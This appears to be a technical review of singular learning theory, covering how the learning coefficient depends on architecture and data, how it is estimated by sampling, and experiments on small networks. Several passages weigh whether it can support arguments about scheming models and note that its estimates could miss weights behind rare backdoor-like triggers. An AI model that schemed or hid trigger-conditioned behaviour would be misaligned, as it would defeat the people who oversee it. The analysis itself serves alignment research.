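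Suppose w has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and the loss is exactly w² in the first model and w⁶ in the second. Then 1% of the first model's weights have a loss below 0.0001, compared with about 22% of the second's. The second model is equivalent to the first with a different prior over slopes, whose density is infinite at a slope of zero. A prior that is finite and positive at the best weights affects only the constant term of the free energy, but this prior changes λ.

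The difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a model has 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, each with its own weight, and the correct output is again zero. If the model uses the cube of each weight instead of the weight itself, λ falls from 500 to about 167. With a million examples, this amounts to a difference of about 6,600 bits, which keeps growing with more data, whereas changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by a bounded number of bits.

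Some results partly link λ across architectures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* shows that λ stays the same when a smooth map takes one set of weights to the other and small changes in the first set can produce every small change in the second. For example, replacing w with w₁ + w₂ leaves λ unchanged. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) considers the rank of the map from weights to outputs, which is the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can move the outputs from a given weight setting. If the map has its full rank k at every setting that reproduces the target, then λ = k/2.

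Two architectures have the same λ at a target if they can express the same functions near it and both have full rank there. Their values of λ can differ only if the rank drops for some weights that compute the target, as it does for w³ at zero. Unfortunately, the rank often drops for functions that a smaller network could compute, and these are natural candidates for simple functions.

### Skalse's polynomial learner

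In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) bases his main objection on the measure's dependence on architecture and data. He starts by asking why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, could fit the training data in many ways that would fail on new images. It can often fit random labels too. Yet it usually finds a function that works on new images, and Skalse does not think singular learning theory explains why.

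His counterexample is a learner with 15 weights that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse describes a learner with 15 weights that is trained on one example, with input 1 and output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse regards the constant function 1 as the simplest, but he says x⁴ has the lowest λ. To compute x⁴, the learner has to set one weight, θ₁, to an exact nonzero value, and the other 14 only have to make four products zero. To compute the constant function, it needs five weights whose product is exactly 1. Although this learner satisfies the theory's assumptions, it would therefore be biased toward the more complex function.

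Skalse argues that singular learning theory cannot, in principle, explain generalisation. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, which turns weights into a function. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they don't determine which functions a particular map favours. Skalse calls the generalisation theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's implicit prior. That guarantee is useful if the implicit prior suits the problems people actually face, which has to be shown separately.

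Skalse prefers to explain generalisation by saying that random weights produce a function f with a probability of roughly 2^(−K(f)), and that SGD behaves roughly like uniform sampling from the weights that fit the data. One could repair the explanation from singular learning theory by adding the premises that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and that regions with low λ mostly contain such functions. Skalse thinks both premises are probably true, but says that anyone who accepts them no longer needs singular learning theory to explain generalisation.

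Suppose his learner's loss is squared error and the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients. Each coefficient then contributes separately to λ. The contribution is 1/2 whether the product must equal 1 or 0, as with the network w₁w₂x in the earlier table, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions.

The extra freedom around x⁴ affects only the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function. Ignoring constants, the volume of good weights is therefore larger around x⁴ than around the constant function by a factor of about (log n)⁴, or about 36,000 at the precision that a million examples allow. Skalse is right about which function this learner favours, but the preference comes from m rather than λ.

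It is easy to build a learner in which λ favours the less simple function. If f(x) = a³ + bx, then λ is 1 for the constant function 1 and 2/3 for the function x. So he is right that a low λ can go with a simple function or a complicated one, depending on the parameter-function map.

Skalse also objects to the theory's reliance on unlimited data. Classical learning theory already covers that case. If a learner always finds the best fit among a limited class of yes-or-no rules, a theorem guarantees that its error comes within ε of the best possible in that class after a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε². A theory still needs to explain why networks generalise from comparatively little data. Murfet answered that it is an empirical question whether a large-sample formula is useful at realistic sizes. He had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked on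 small datasets, but considered the matter open for large language models.

### What survives the replies

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by the claim that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. He replied that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior, and the map from weights to distributions. The polynomial example works because λ takes its awkward map into account. He also thought that λ/n, the leading term in the Bayesian generalisation error, was a satisfying answer to a question about generalisation, although many deep learning researchers are asking a different question.

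Forré is right about λ, but this doesn't answer Skalse's main point. The theorems assume a given map from parameters to functions, and don't explain why the maps of real networks would give low values of λ to functions that people consider simple.

Murfet distinguished two puzzles about generalisation in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is how a model with more weights than data points can generalise well at all. He thinks the theory comes close to solving this, apart from questions about finite data, SGD and the technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, when other singular models might not. He said the theory does not solve this, and that any solution has to use some fact about neural networks. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

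Murfet still thinks the theory makes the second puzzle more tractable. If one draws a single weight setting from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss available and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse agreed that this was a real step, but expected faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

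Other commenters suggested features of networks that might link λ to ordinary simplicity. One described a network of ReLU units, which builds a function of one variable out of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends has more free directions. Another took a network with four hidden units and compared a target that needs three of them with one that needs all four. If each unit computes a·tanh(bx), a unit that the target needs usually has two weights to set and adds 1 to λ, while a spare unit only needs one of its weights to be zero and adds at most 1/2.

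These arguments support a connection between a low λ and a small network, which is one kind of simplicity, but do not establish one between a low λ and short programs. Skalse himself wrote in the thread that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the theorems prove.

His own explanation has a similar gap, as another commenter noticed. The bound of 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor, holds for any parameter-function map that has a short description, including that of an ordinary polynomial fit. It implies that complex functions take up little of the weight space, but not that simple functions take up much. Some simple functions also take up little. For example, a feedforward network has trouble with a function whose short program relies on a loop. Neither theory predicts whether networks have trouble with fewer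 simple functions than other models do, so this has to be tested by experiment.

The remaining objection is therefore narrower than Skalse's original claim, but it matters for alignment. We can't infer from a goal's short description that it has a low λ, or the reverse, without a further assumption about the architecture.

### Which differences the data test

λ depends on the data because the loss that defines it is averaged over the training distribution. In Skalse's example, the only training input is 1, so the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. The weight θ₁ can always adjust that sum, which makes the loss quadratic in one direction and flat in the other 14. λ is then 1/2, with m = 1, for all five functions, and his learner's preference for x⁴ on that dataset comes entirely from the constant term. If the data contain five different inputs, λ rises to 5/2 for the same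 architecture and functions, because the loss then depends on more of the differences between functions.

The exact value of λ does not depend on how often a weight affects the loss, as long as it sometimes does. Suppose the excess loss is w₁² + 10⁻⁹w₂², because w₂ matters for only one input in a billion. Then λ is 1, the same as if both weights mattered for every input. But after a million examples, an error of 1 in w₂ raises the total loss by only 0.001, so the posterior hardly constrains w₂ and the free energy grows as if λ were 1/2. The effect of w₂ on this growth becomes noticeable only after about a billion examples.

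### Modes of the training text

For language models, Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a precise definition of common and rare patterns. Take all contexts x and continuations y of fixed lengths. Let q(y|x) be the probability that y follows x, and q(x) the probability of the context. They form a table with a column for each context, a row for each continuation, and entries

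q(y|x) √q(x).

Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into a sum of simpler ones, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode consists of one number for each context, one number for each continuation, and a strength called the singular value. If a context x is always followed by the same continuation, and that continuation never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode with singular value √q(x). A context that makes up one millionth of the text gives a singular value of 0.001.

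They also computed modes from the Pile, a large collection of text, using a version of the table without the factor √q(x). In one of the strongest modes, words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" are followed by a comma. In another, phrases such as "in response" and "in order" are followed by "to". Others involve closing brackets or line breaks.

Dropping all modes below some cutoff leaves a coarser description of the text. The numbers that remain may not be valid probabilities, so Chen and Murfet use the closest probability distribution that can be built from the remaining modes, which they call the effective true distribution. Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, estimates of λ made with the full distribution are close to those made with the effective one.

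These estimates come from a random walk of noisy gradient steps around the trained weights w\*, with an extra pull back towards w\*. Researchers subtract the loss at w\* from the average loss during the walk, then multiply the difference by nβ. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss constrains the walk.

The proof compares two walks that start at the same point and receive the same noise, one for each distribution. It assumes that switching distributions changes the gradient of the loss by less than A, and the loss itself by less than B, throughout the region that the walks explore. At each step the difference in gradients can push the walks apart by a limited amount. The pull towards w\* brings them back together, provided it is stronger than the curvature of the loss. With large enough samples, and a constant step size, the two estimates then probably differ by no more than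 about

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Here γ is the strength of the pull, Q limits how steep the loss is, and M limits its curvature. For a language model with 6.9 billion weights, Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300 and consider Q = 10 reasonable. If M is 20, the bound is 10A + 20B, so A and B would both have to be about 0.03 to guarantee that the estimates differ by less than 1.

It is uncertain whether real networks meet these conditions. With those settings, M must be below 30. The authors cite an M of 150 for a small image network and found no estimates for large transformers. They suggest that adjusting nβ and γ could bring the limit to the same order of magnitude. They don't measure A or B, but they argue that their assumptions about both are plausible. For instance, they argue that a network without the capacity to memorise rare word pairs has little gradient for learning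 them.

The curvature condition also has a side effect. Suppose the loss rises as aw² in some direction. The exact λ gets 1/2 from this direction for any positive a. In the estimate, the pull adds its own quadratic term, and the direction contributes

½ × 2nβa / (2nβa + γ).

The theorem requires the pull to be stronger than the curvature, so 2nβa is less than γ and each such direction contributes less than 1/4. The estimate therefore misses more than half of what an ordinary quadratic direction adds to λ whenever the theorem applies. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction with a = 1 contributes only about 0.03, although a posterior based on a million examples would constrain it tightly.

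Chen and Murfet proved their result for estimates of λ, not for λ itself, which counts even the rarest pattern if it constrains the weights. They describe β as controlling resolution, because raising it lets the estimate pick up finer patterns. This matters for alignment because an estimate of λ could largely miss weights that matter only in rare contexts, such as those behind a response to an unusual trigger, even when the training data include some examples.

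### One network or AI systems in general

λ should depend on the architecture and the data, since both affect what the network learns and someone predicting the result of a particular training run knows both. In the thread, Skalse noted that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, generalise differently from fully connected ones. He thought it fairly likely that such differences could strongly affect the chance that a model becomes goal-directed. A measure that was the same for every architecture could not reflect this.

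λ also has an advantage here over Kolmogorov complexity, because a training run fixes the architecture and the data but doesn't pick out a universal machine. It may be hard to find out which of two solutions has the lower λ, but the question has an answer.

Arguments like Hubinger's, however, are meant to apply to advanced AI systems generally, including ones that nobody has designed yet. The lack of an invariance theorem across architectures is a serious weakness in these arguments, because a schemer's solution might have a lower λ than the intended one in one transformer and a higher λ in another. One commenter proposed a "wild conjecture" that the values of λ in any two classes of models are related up to a constant, after a suitable rescaling. Skalse replied that, as stated, this seemed trivially true, since λ has a maximum and a minimum in each class. Bushnaq's simulation conjectures,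 if true, would relate some architectures through the programs they can run. Without such a result, anyone making a general argument from λ would have to show that the solutions rank the same way across the architectures developers are likely to use.

The dependence on data causes a different problem, because alignment arguments often compare goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose someone adds a second example to Skalse's training set, with input −1 and output 1. This rules out the functions x and x³ by raising their loss. The functions 1, x² and x⁴ still fit, but λ is now 1 for all three, so it can't be used to choose between them. Yet on an input of 2, which is not in the training data, they give 1, 4 and 16.

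## Trained networks that do not meet the theorems' conditions

The free energy formula assumes that all the best weight settings give the same distribution and that the weights in question are at a minimum of the expected loss. A large network trained on real data may satisfy neither condition. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for such a network, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

### Data that no weights reproduce

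No setting of a language model's weights reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. The volume law doesn't require an exact match, but the free energy formula requires relatively finite variance, which means that the average squared log ratio is at most a constant times the excess loss. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

The condition always fails when two equally good weight settings make different predictions. Their excess loss relative to each other is zero, so the condition would require the log ratio to be zero everywhere, which would make the two distributions identical. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives an example with two weights. The target rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −2 to −1, stays at 1, and falls back to 0 between 1 and 2. The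 model is a single S-shaped curve, so it can match the rise or the fall but not both, and by symmetry the two fits are equally good.

They prove that with finitely many such distributions, and the variance condition satisfied around each one, the expected free energy is

E[Fₙ] = nℓ(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

The new term appears because, by chance, one of the distributions will fit any given sample better than the others, and this advantage grows like √n. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the regions' learning coefficients, weighted by how likely each region is to contain the best-fitting distribution. In the S-curve example, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the formula gives a μ of about 1.8. At a million examples, μ√n is about 1,800 and λ log n is about 14.

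So if two solutions have the same expected loss but disagree on training inputs, random variation in the training sample can easily outweigh a difference in λ. Solutions that agree on every training input have the same training loss, so this problem doesn't arise. Arguments about scheming are usually about this second case, so the result weakens them less than it might seem to.

The condition can also fail when the best distribution is unique. Suppose a model predicts two numbers as w and w², with noise of variance 1 on each, and the numbers' true averages are 0 and 1/2. The excess loss is w⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. But the log ratio changes in proportion to w, so its average square is about w², which is far larger than w⁴ near zero. Sampling noise pushes the posterior away from w = 0 and lowers the free energy by an amount proportional to n^(1/3). For a typical sample of a million examples, this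 reduction is about 60, while λ log n is about 3.5.

### Estimating λ by sampling

As a formula, the sampling estimate from the previous section, which Lau and colleagues introduced, is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ [ average of ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(w\*) ],

where the average is over the sampled weights. (This λ̂ is unrelated to the average in the previous formula.) The probability density of a sampled setting w is proportional to

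exp( −nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|² ).

We can see why this works by ignoring γ and taking m = 1. By the volume law, the density of weights with excess loss t is then proportional to t^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by exp(−nβt) makes the average of t equal to λ/(nβ), and multiplying that average by nβ gives λ.

Watanabe showed that at inverse temperature β = 1/log n, the sampled average of the total loss has the same two leading terms as the free energy. For a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. The remaining random error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), or about 1.3 when λ is 50.

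The pull towards w\*, with strength γ, replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient in the free energy with the pull equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. Nobody has proved this, and they leave the conditions to future work.

The random walk that produces the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights by

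(ε/2) [ −nβ × (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ(w\* − w) ]

and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight. Using a batch in place of the whole dataset makes this affordable for large networks. In exchange, as Furman and Lau acknowledge, it gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting. The walk starts with no excess loss, and the loss rises until the noise and the gradient balance. If the steps are too small or too few, the walk never reaches that balance and the estimate is too low. Even a slow upward drift in the loss can indicate a serious underestimate. For this reason, they discarded the first 90% of the steps in their tests on linear networks. If the steps are too large, the walk becomes numerically unstable, and the estimate may be far too high or overflow.

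An estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for the true λ. This happens when the walk finds weights with a lower loss than w\*, either because w\* was not a minimum or because the walk moved into a better region. A shorter walk or smaller steps may prevent this, but may also explore too little. A stronger pull keeps the walk near w\*, but if γ is too large, the samples reflect the pull much more than the loss. In their experiments on image classifiers, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

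### Estimates away from a minimum

The volume definition of the LLC requires w\* to have the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. If w\* is on a slope, about half of any small ball around it has a lower loss than w\* does. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights with loss below ℓ(w\*) + ε then tends to about half the ball's volume instead of zero, as it should. The exponent that defines the LLC would therefore be zero at any point on a slope, whatever the network had learned.

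The sampling formula still returns a number there. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works it out for a perfectly straight slope with gradient g:

λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

A gradient of length 3 gives an estimate of −3 when nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the settings for the language model in the previous section. An alternative estimate, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across the samples, gives +3 at the same point. This estimate does not require ℓ(w\*) and converges to λ under suitable conditions, but its value on this slope is not a learning coefficient either.

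At a real checkpoint, the estimate combines the effects of slope in some directions and curvature in others. An estimate of 20 might consist of 25 from curvature and −5 from slope. If the slope later flattened and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to 25, and a researcher might conclude that the network had become more complex. Estimates from the middle of training are better understood as measures of how the network responds to disturbances whose size depends on both γ and the network.

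Cai also found that batch noise can hide changes in the variance-based estimate. The loss varies between batches even when the weights are fixed, which inflates the variance. Cai measured this extra variance by repeating evaluations at the same weights, then subtracted it. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the corrected estimate dipped in the middle of training and rose again, while the uncorrected one kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate. The early drop and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization width, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of localization width, at least for networks this small.

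### Checks against known values

The best test of an estimator for the learning coefficient, λ, is a model whose λ is known. For large models, that means deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ in 2024. These networks multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss is highly degenerate.

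According to Furman and Lau, the SGLD estimate had previously recovered the true value only in toy models with two weights. Furman and Lau, as well as Lau and colleagues, then tested it on hundreds of random linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates were close to Aoyagi's values across the whole range. The estimates stayed accurate when they first trained the networks with SGD instead of starting from weights known to be optimal. They had to tune the step size separately for different network sizes.

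Both papers acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the best weights, but the estimates were for randomly chosen best weights. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the formula therefore gave only a lower bound. Its own benchmark has the exact LLC at every point tested. Some are "special" points, the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's value is exact. The others are "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. Finding the LLC at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited the networks used for these points to about 10,000 weights.

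They compared five samplers. On networks with 10 million weights, plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more reliably put pairs of networks in the right order. When the steps are too large, RMSPropSGLD fails in an obvious way, while SGLD may return a wrong answer that looks plausible.

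The errors also depended on the kind of point. In the smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but too low at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were too high at generic points, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Both patterns tend to exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate solutions, so an estimator may rank two solutions correctly but greatly overstate the gap between them.

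None of these samplers has been proven to work here. Existing convergence theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast whenever N is more than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

Tests on nonlinear networks are less direct:

| Model | Check | What it leaves open |
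|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units | SGLD agrees with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset | Both estimates could differ from the true λ |
| Small ReLU networks with rescaled layers | Estimate stays the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling | The experimenters adjusted the sampler by hand to match the rescaling |
| Two-layer transformer with 3.3 million weights | Ten training runs give similar estimates | Consistent estimates can share an error |
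| Four-layer transformer | RMSPropSGLD gives more consistent curves than SGLD | True λ unknown |

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* adds a check of estimated λ against a theoretical prediction for a nonlinear network. The network has K hidden units that square their inputs, and it learns to add two numbers modulo p. For a generic solution, under certain conditions on the sizes, the predicted value is λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The estimates rose linearly with both K and p, but they would also do so if every estimate were off by the same factor. With K = 100 and p = 53, the prediction is 7,900, which is close to the 7,950 for a regular model with the same 15,900 weights. The check therefore tests whether the estimator counts ordinary directions properly, but gives little evidence about its accuracy under strong degeneracy.

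The linear-network benchmark also cannot be used to test whether samplers handle directions in which the loss rises like w⁴, as in the earlier table. In linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that leave the set of best weights. In general, that value is only an upper bound, and w⁴ directions bring λ below it.

Estimates of λ for large transformers can't be checked against exact values, because the only known general method for finding λ exactly is to resolve the singularities of the loss, which is intractable at this size. A test on a linear network with 100 million weights shows that the sampler can work with that many weights. It may still be inaccurate on a transformer of that size trained on text, where the variance condition may not hold and the weights may not be at a minimum.

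### One direction at several scales

Even a perfect sampler with plenty of data can return a number far from λ, because it explores the loss at a finite scale. Suppose a network has a single weight, with excess loss

K(w) = w⁴ + 0.01w².

The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. For losses well above that, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/4). For losses well below it, the quadratic term dominates and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2). The definition takes ε to zero, so λ is exactly 1/2. Without the pull towards w\*, the estimates are:

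| nβ | Average excess loss of the samples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.49 |

The pull can lower the estimate much further, as it did for the quadratic direction in the previous section. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the estimate here is below 0.001.

The estimate at a coarse scale can be appropriate. With 1,000 examples, the posterior responds mainly to differences in loss of about 0.001, where this weight behaves as if λ were close to 1/4. The exact value would mislead someone who wants to know which solution the posterior favours at that sample size. But it is a mistake to treat an estimate from one scale as the λ in a theorem about unlimited data.

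The scale can change which solution looks simpler. Suppose solution A has three weights with the loss above, and solution B has two weights that each contribute w² to the loss. B's estimate is 1 at every scale, while A's is about 0.8 at nβ = 100 and about 1.5 at nβ = 1,000,000. A researcher who used only nβ = 100 would rank A as simpler, although its true λ is 1.5.

### Rankings and absolute values

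The estimates are most reliable for comparing checkpoints from the same training run, with the same data and sampler settings, because some errors then affect every checkpoint similarly. Lau and colleagues recommend such relative comparisons for networks whose true λ is unknown. The A and B example is a reason to repeat the comparison at several values of nβ and γ, and to trust a ranking only if it holds across them.

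The estimates can also show when something changes during training. A sudden jump in the estimate that persists across scales and random seeds is good evidence that the shape of the loss around the weights has changed. Finding out whether λ itself changed, or the slope, or the amount of batch noise, takes further work. Later experiments mostly use the estimator to detect such changes.

An absolute figure for a deployed model is much harder to defend, and the alignment argument would need a very precise one. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights. A 1% error in that estimate would be 10 units of λ, which would change the posterior odds by about 200 bits at a million examples. The largest difference between goals in Carlsmith's example was 50 bits, which corresponds to about 2.5 units, or 0.25% of the estimate.

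## Experiments on supervised networks

Most experiments estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, at successive points as one network trains. Patterns in these estimates support the theory only to the extent that SGD behaves like the Bayesian posterior that the free energy formula describes.

### The objection from local search

Kaarel Hänni, who has debated this question with Bushnaq, thinks that Bayesian updating over a network's weights is typically a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent. Gradient descent reaches a solution only if a series of small changes to the weights, most of which lower the loss, leads there. A Bayesian learner assigns probability to every setting of the weights that fits the data, whether or not such a path exists.

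One example is the parity problem, in which each input is a string of 100 bits and the label says whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of those that remain, so a Bayesian who considers all of them needs only slightly more than 100 examples. Ordinary linear algebra can also find the subset from about that many, because each example is one linear equation in 100 unknowns. But a network that tracks all but one of the hidden positions is right only half the time, the same as if it had found none, so the slope of the loss provides almost no guidance for training.

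Dmitry Vaintrob, who took part in the same debate, thinks training does favour degenerate solutions, but only among small modifications of what the network has already learned. A network that already has concepts of language and logic might solve parity indirectly and end up with a less degenerate solution than the one the posterior favours, although both give the same answers. If this is right, a goal with a low λ has no advantage when training can't reach it.

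Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal. He replied that small steps can add up to a search that isn't local over long periods, because a learner can acquire rules for choosing which problem to work on next. Hoogland (2025) gave a more practical answer in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He treats Bayesian learning as an idealized model of SGD, derives predictions from it, and checks them on networks trained with SGD, though he grants that this leaves a gap.

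That gap is hard to measure in large networks because nobody can sample their full posterior. Hänni expects that a sampler given a realistic amount of time would move from its starting point to a nearby good fit and stay there, much as SGD does. A direct comparison therefore requires a very small network.

### Pentagons and hexagons

One such comparison, by Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used a network with 18 weights. It compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them, and only one input is nonzero at a time. The network computes

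ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W has two rows and six columns, and b holds six offsets. One can draw each column of W as an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows form a regular polygon.

The hexagon uses all six arrows. The loss doesn't change when the whole figure rotates, so λ is (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. The pentagon doesn't use one input, so that input's arrow and offset are free to vary. This removes three more constraints, so λ is 7. The hexagon's loss is 0.048 and the pentagon's is 0.069.

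Using the free energy formula, Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and found the switch between 600 and 700. (The constant terms matter at this scale. The loss and λ log n alone would put the switch near 450 or 1,010 examples, depending on whether one counts the squared error in full or by half.)

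They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square so that the runs would pass through several solutions. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the polygons they had already identified, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior for 1,000 examples favours the hexagon.

Degeneracy probably explains this. Near the pentagon, small changes to the unused arrow and its offset have no effect on the loss. These flat directions give the pentagon its low λ, and they also keep SGD there because the gradient does not move it toward using the sixth input.

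The shared plateaus are weaker evidence than they may seem, because some agreement was likely anyway. SGD slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero, and the posterior concentrates around the same kind of point. Each run also used a fixed set of 1,000 examples, so the posterior stayed the same while the network moved from one solution to the next. Comparing training time to a growing sample is therefore only an analogy.

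Chen and colleagues concluded that a transition in the posterior need not occur in SGD, but they proposed that whenever SGD moves between two solutions, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and is inconclusive for those two.

### Stages in which λ falls

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stages of training in which λ falls. When the posterior moves to a new solution as the sample grows, the new solution normally has a lower loss but a higher λ. The falls therefore suggest that SGD makes some transitions that the posterior does not.

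Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers and marked a new stage wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in what the networks computed. Both networks went through five stages, and the researchers could interpret the first four in each.

The language model had about three million weights. In its first 900 steps it learned which tokens tend to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The estimated λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this may have to do with how the heads interact, but they don't have a firm explanation.

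The other network had about 50,000 weights. It received pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the next y. By step 40,000 it had learned to work out the rule from the earlier pairs. From then until step 320,000, the estimated λ fell considerably. Many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero during this period, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

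The network's predictions on typical sequences kept improving during these stages. The later solution therefore had a lower loss and a lower estimated λ, and apart from constant terms the posterior would give it more weight at every sample size. A Bayesian learner would have no reason to visit the earlier solution first, but SGD did, presumably because of the route it took from its starting point. The λ estimates were made at weights that may not be minima, so part of the fall could reflect a change in slope. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of the stages with falling λ an open problem.

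The network also became worse at handling unusually large inputs over the same period. So a falling λ doesn't guarantee better behaviour outside the training distribution.

λ did well at detecting changes in these experiments. Other training seeds gave similar stages, and in the regression network, standard measures of curvature didn't clearly show the boundaries between stages. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and they describe the two networks as case studies.

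### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case that fits the Bayesian account better. They also trained transformers on hidden linear rules, but drew them from a fixed list of M rules, with the largest finite M being 32,768. Each rule was a vector of eight random numbers, and each sequence had 16 noisy (x, y) pairs.

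A network can do this task by applying ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small coefficients and works for any linear rule. It can also memorise the list and work out which of the listed rules best fit the pairs so far. For any finite M, memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse on rules that aren't on the list.

At intermediate values of M, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the memorising solution. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that shifts during training, favouring the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later. They report that estimates of λ for the two solutions support this explanation.

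The effect of M also fits this account. A network has to store 8M numbers to memorise the list, so that solution becomes more complex as M grows. Its advantage in loss also shrinks, because a long list of random rules is hard to distinguish from the full range of possible rules. With a long enough list, a network should stay close to ridge regression throughout training.

But a general solution might also come first because SGD learns it faster. Carroll and colleagues mention an earlier model of this kind for a related classification task. The order of the solutions alone can't show which explanation is right.

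### Waiting times and training splits

In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later finds a general solution that does well on new examples. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy predicts how long this delay lasts. The hypothesis, which comes from chemistry, is that the delay depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the memorising and the general solution.

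Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs for training, and 168 of them grokked. The logarithm of the waiting time had a negative slope when plotted against the change in free energy, but the fit had a low R². Lakkapragada counted the negative slope as support, although the formula as printed gives a positive slope if its constant is positive. In 60 runs of the toy model with polygons, the slope was positive, but it became negative with a different method for detecting transitions. Lakkapragada called that result inconclusive.

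The hypothesis may also rely on the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting and end states, and two states can differ greatly in energy with only a low barrier between them. λ describes each solution but gives little information about the barriers between them. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate the barriers as future work.

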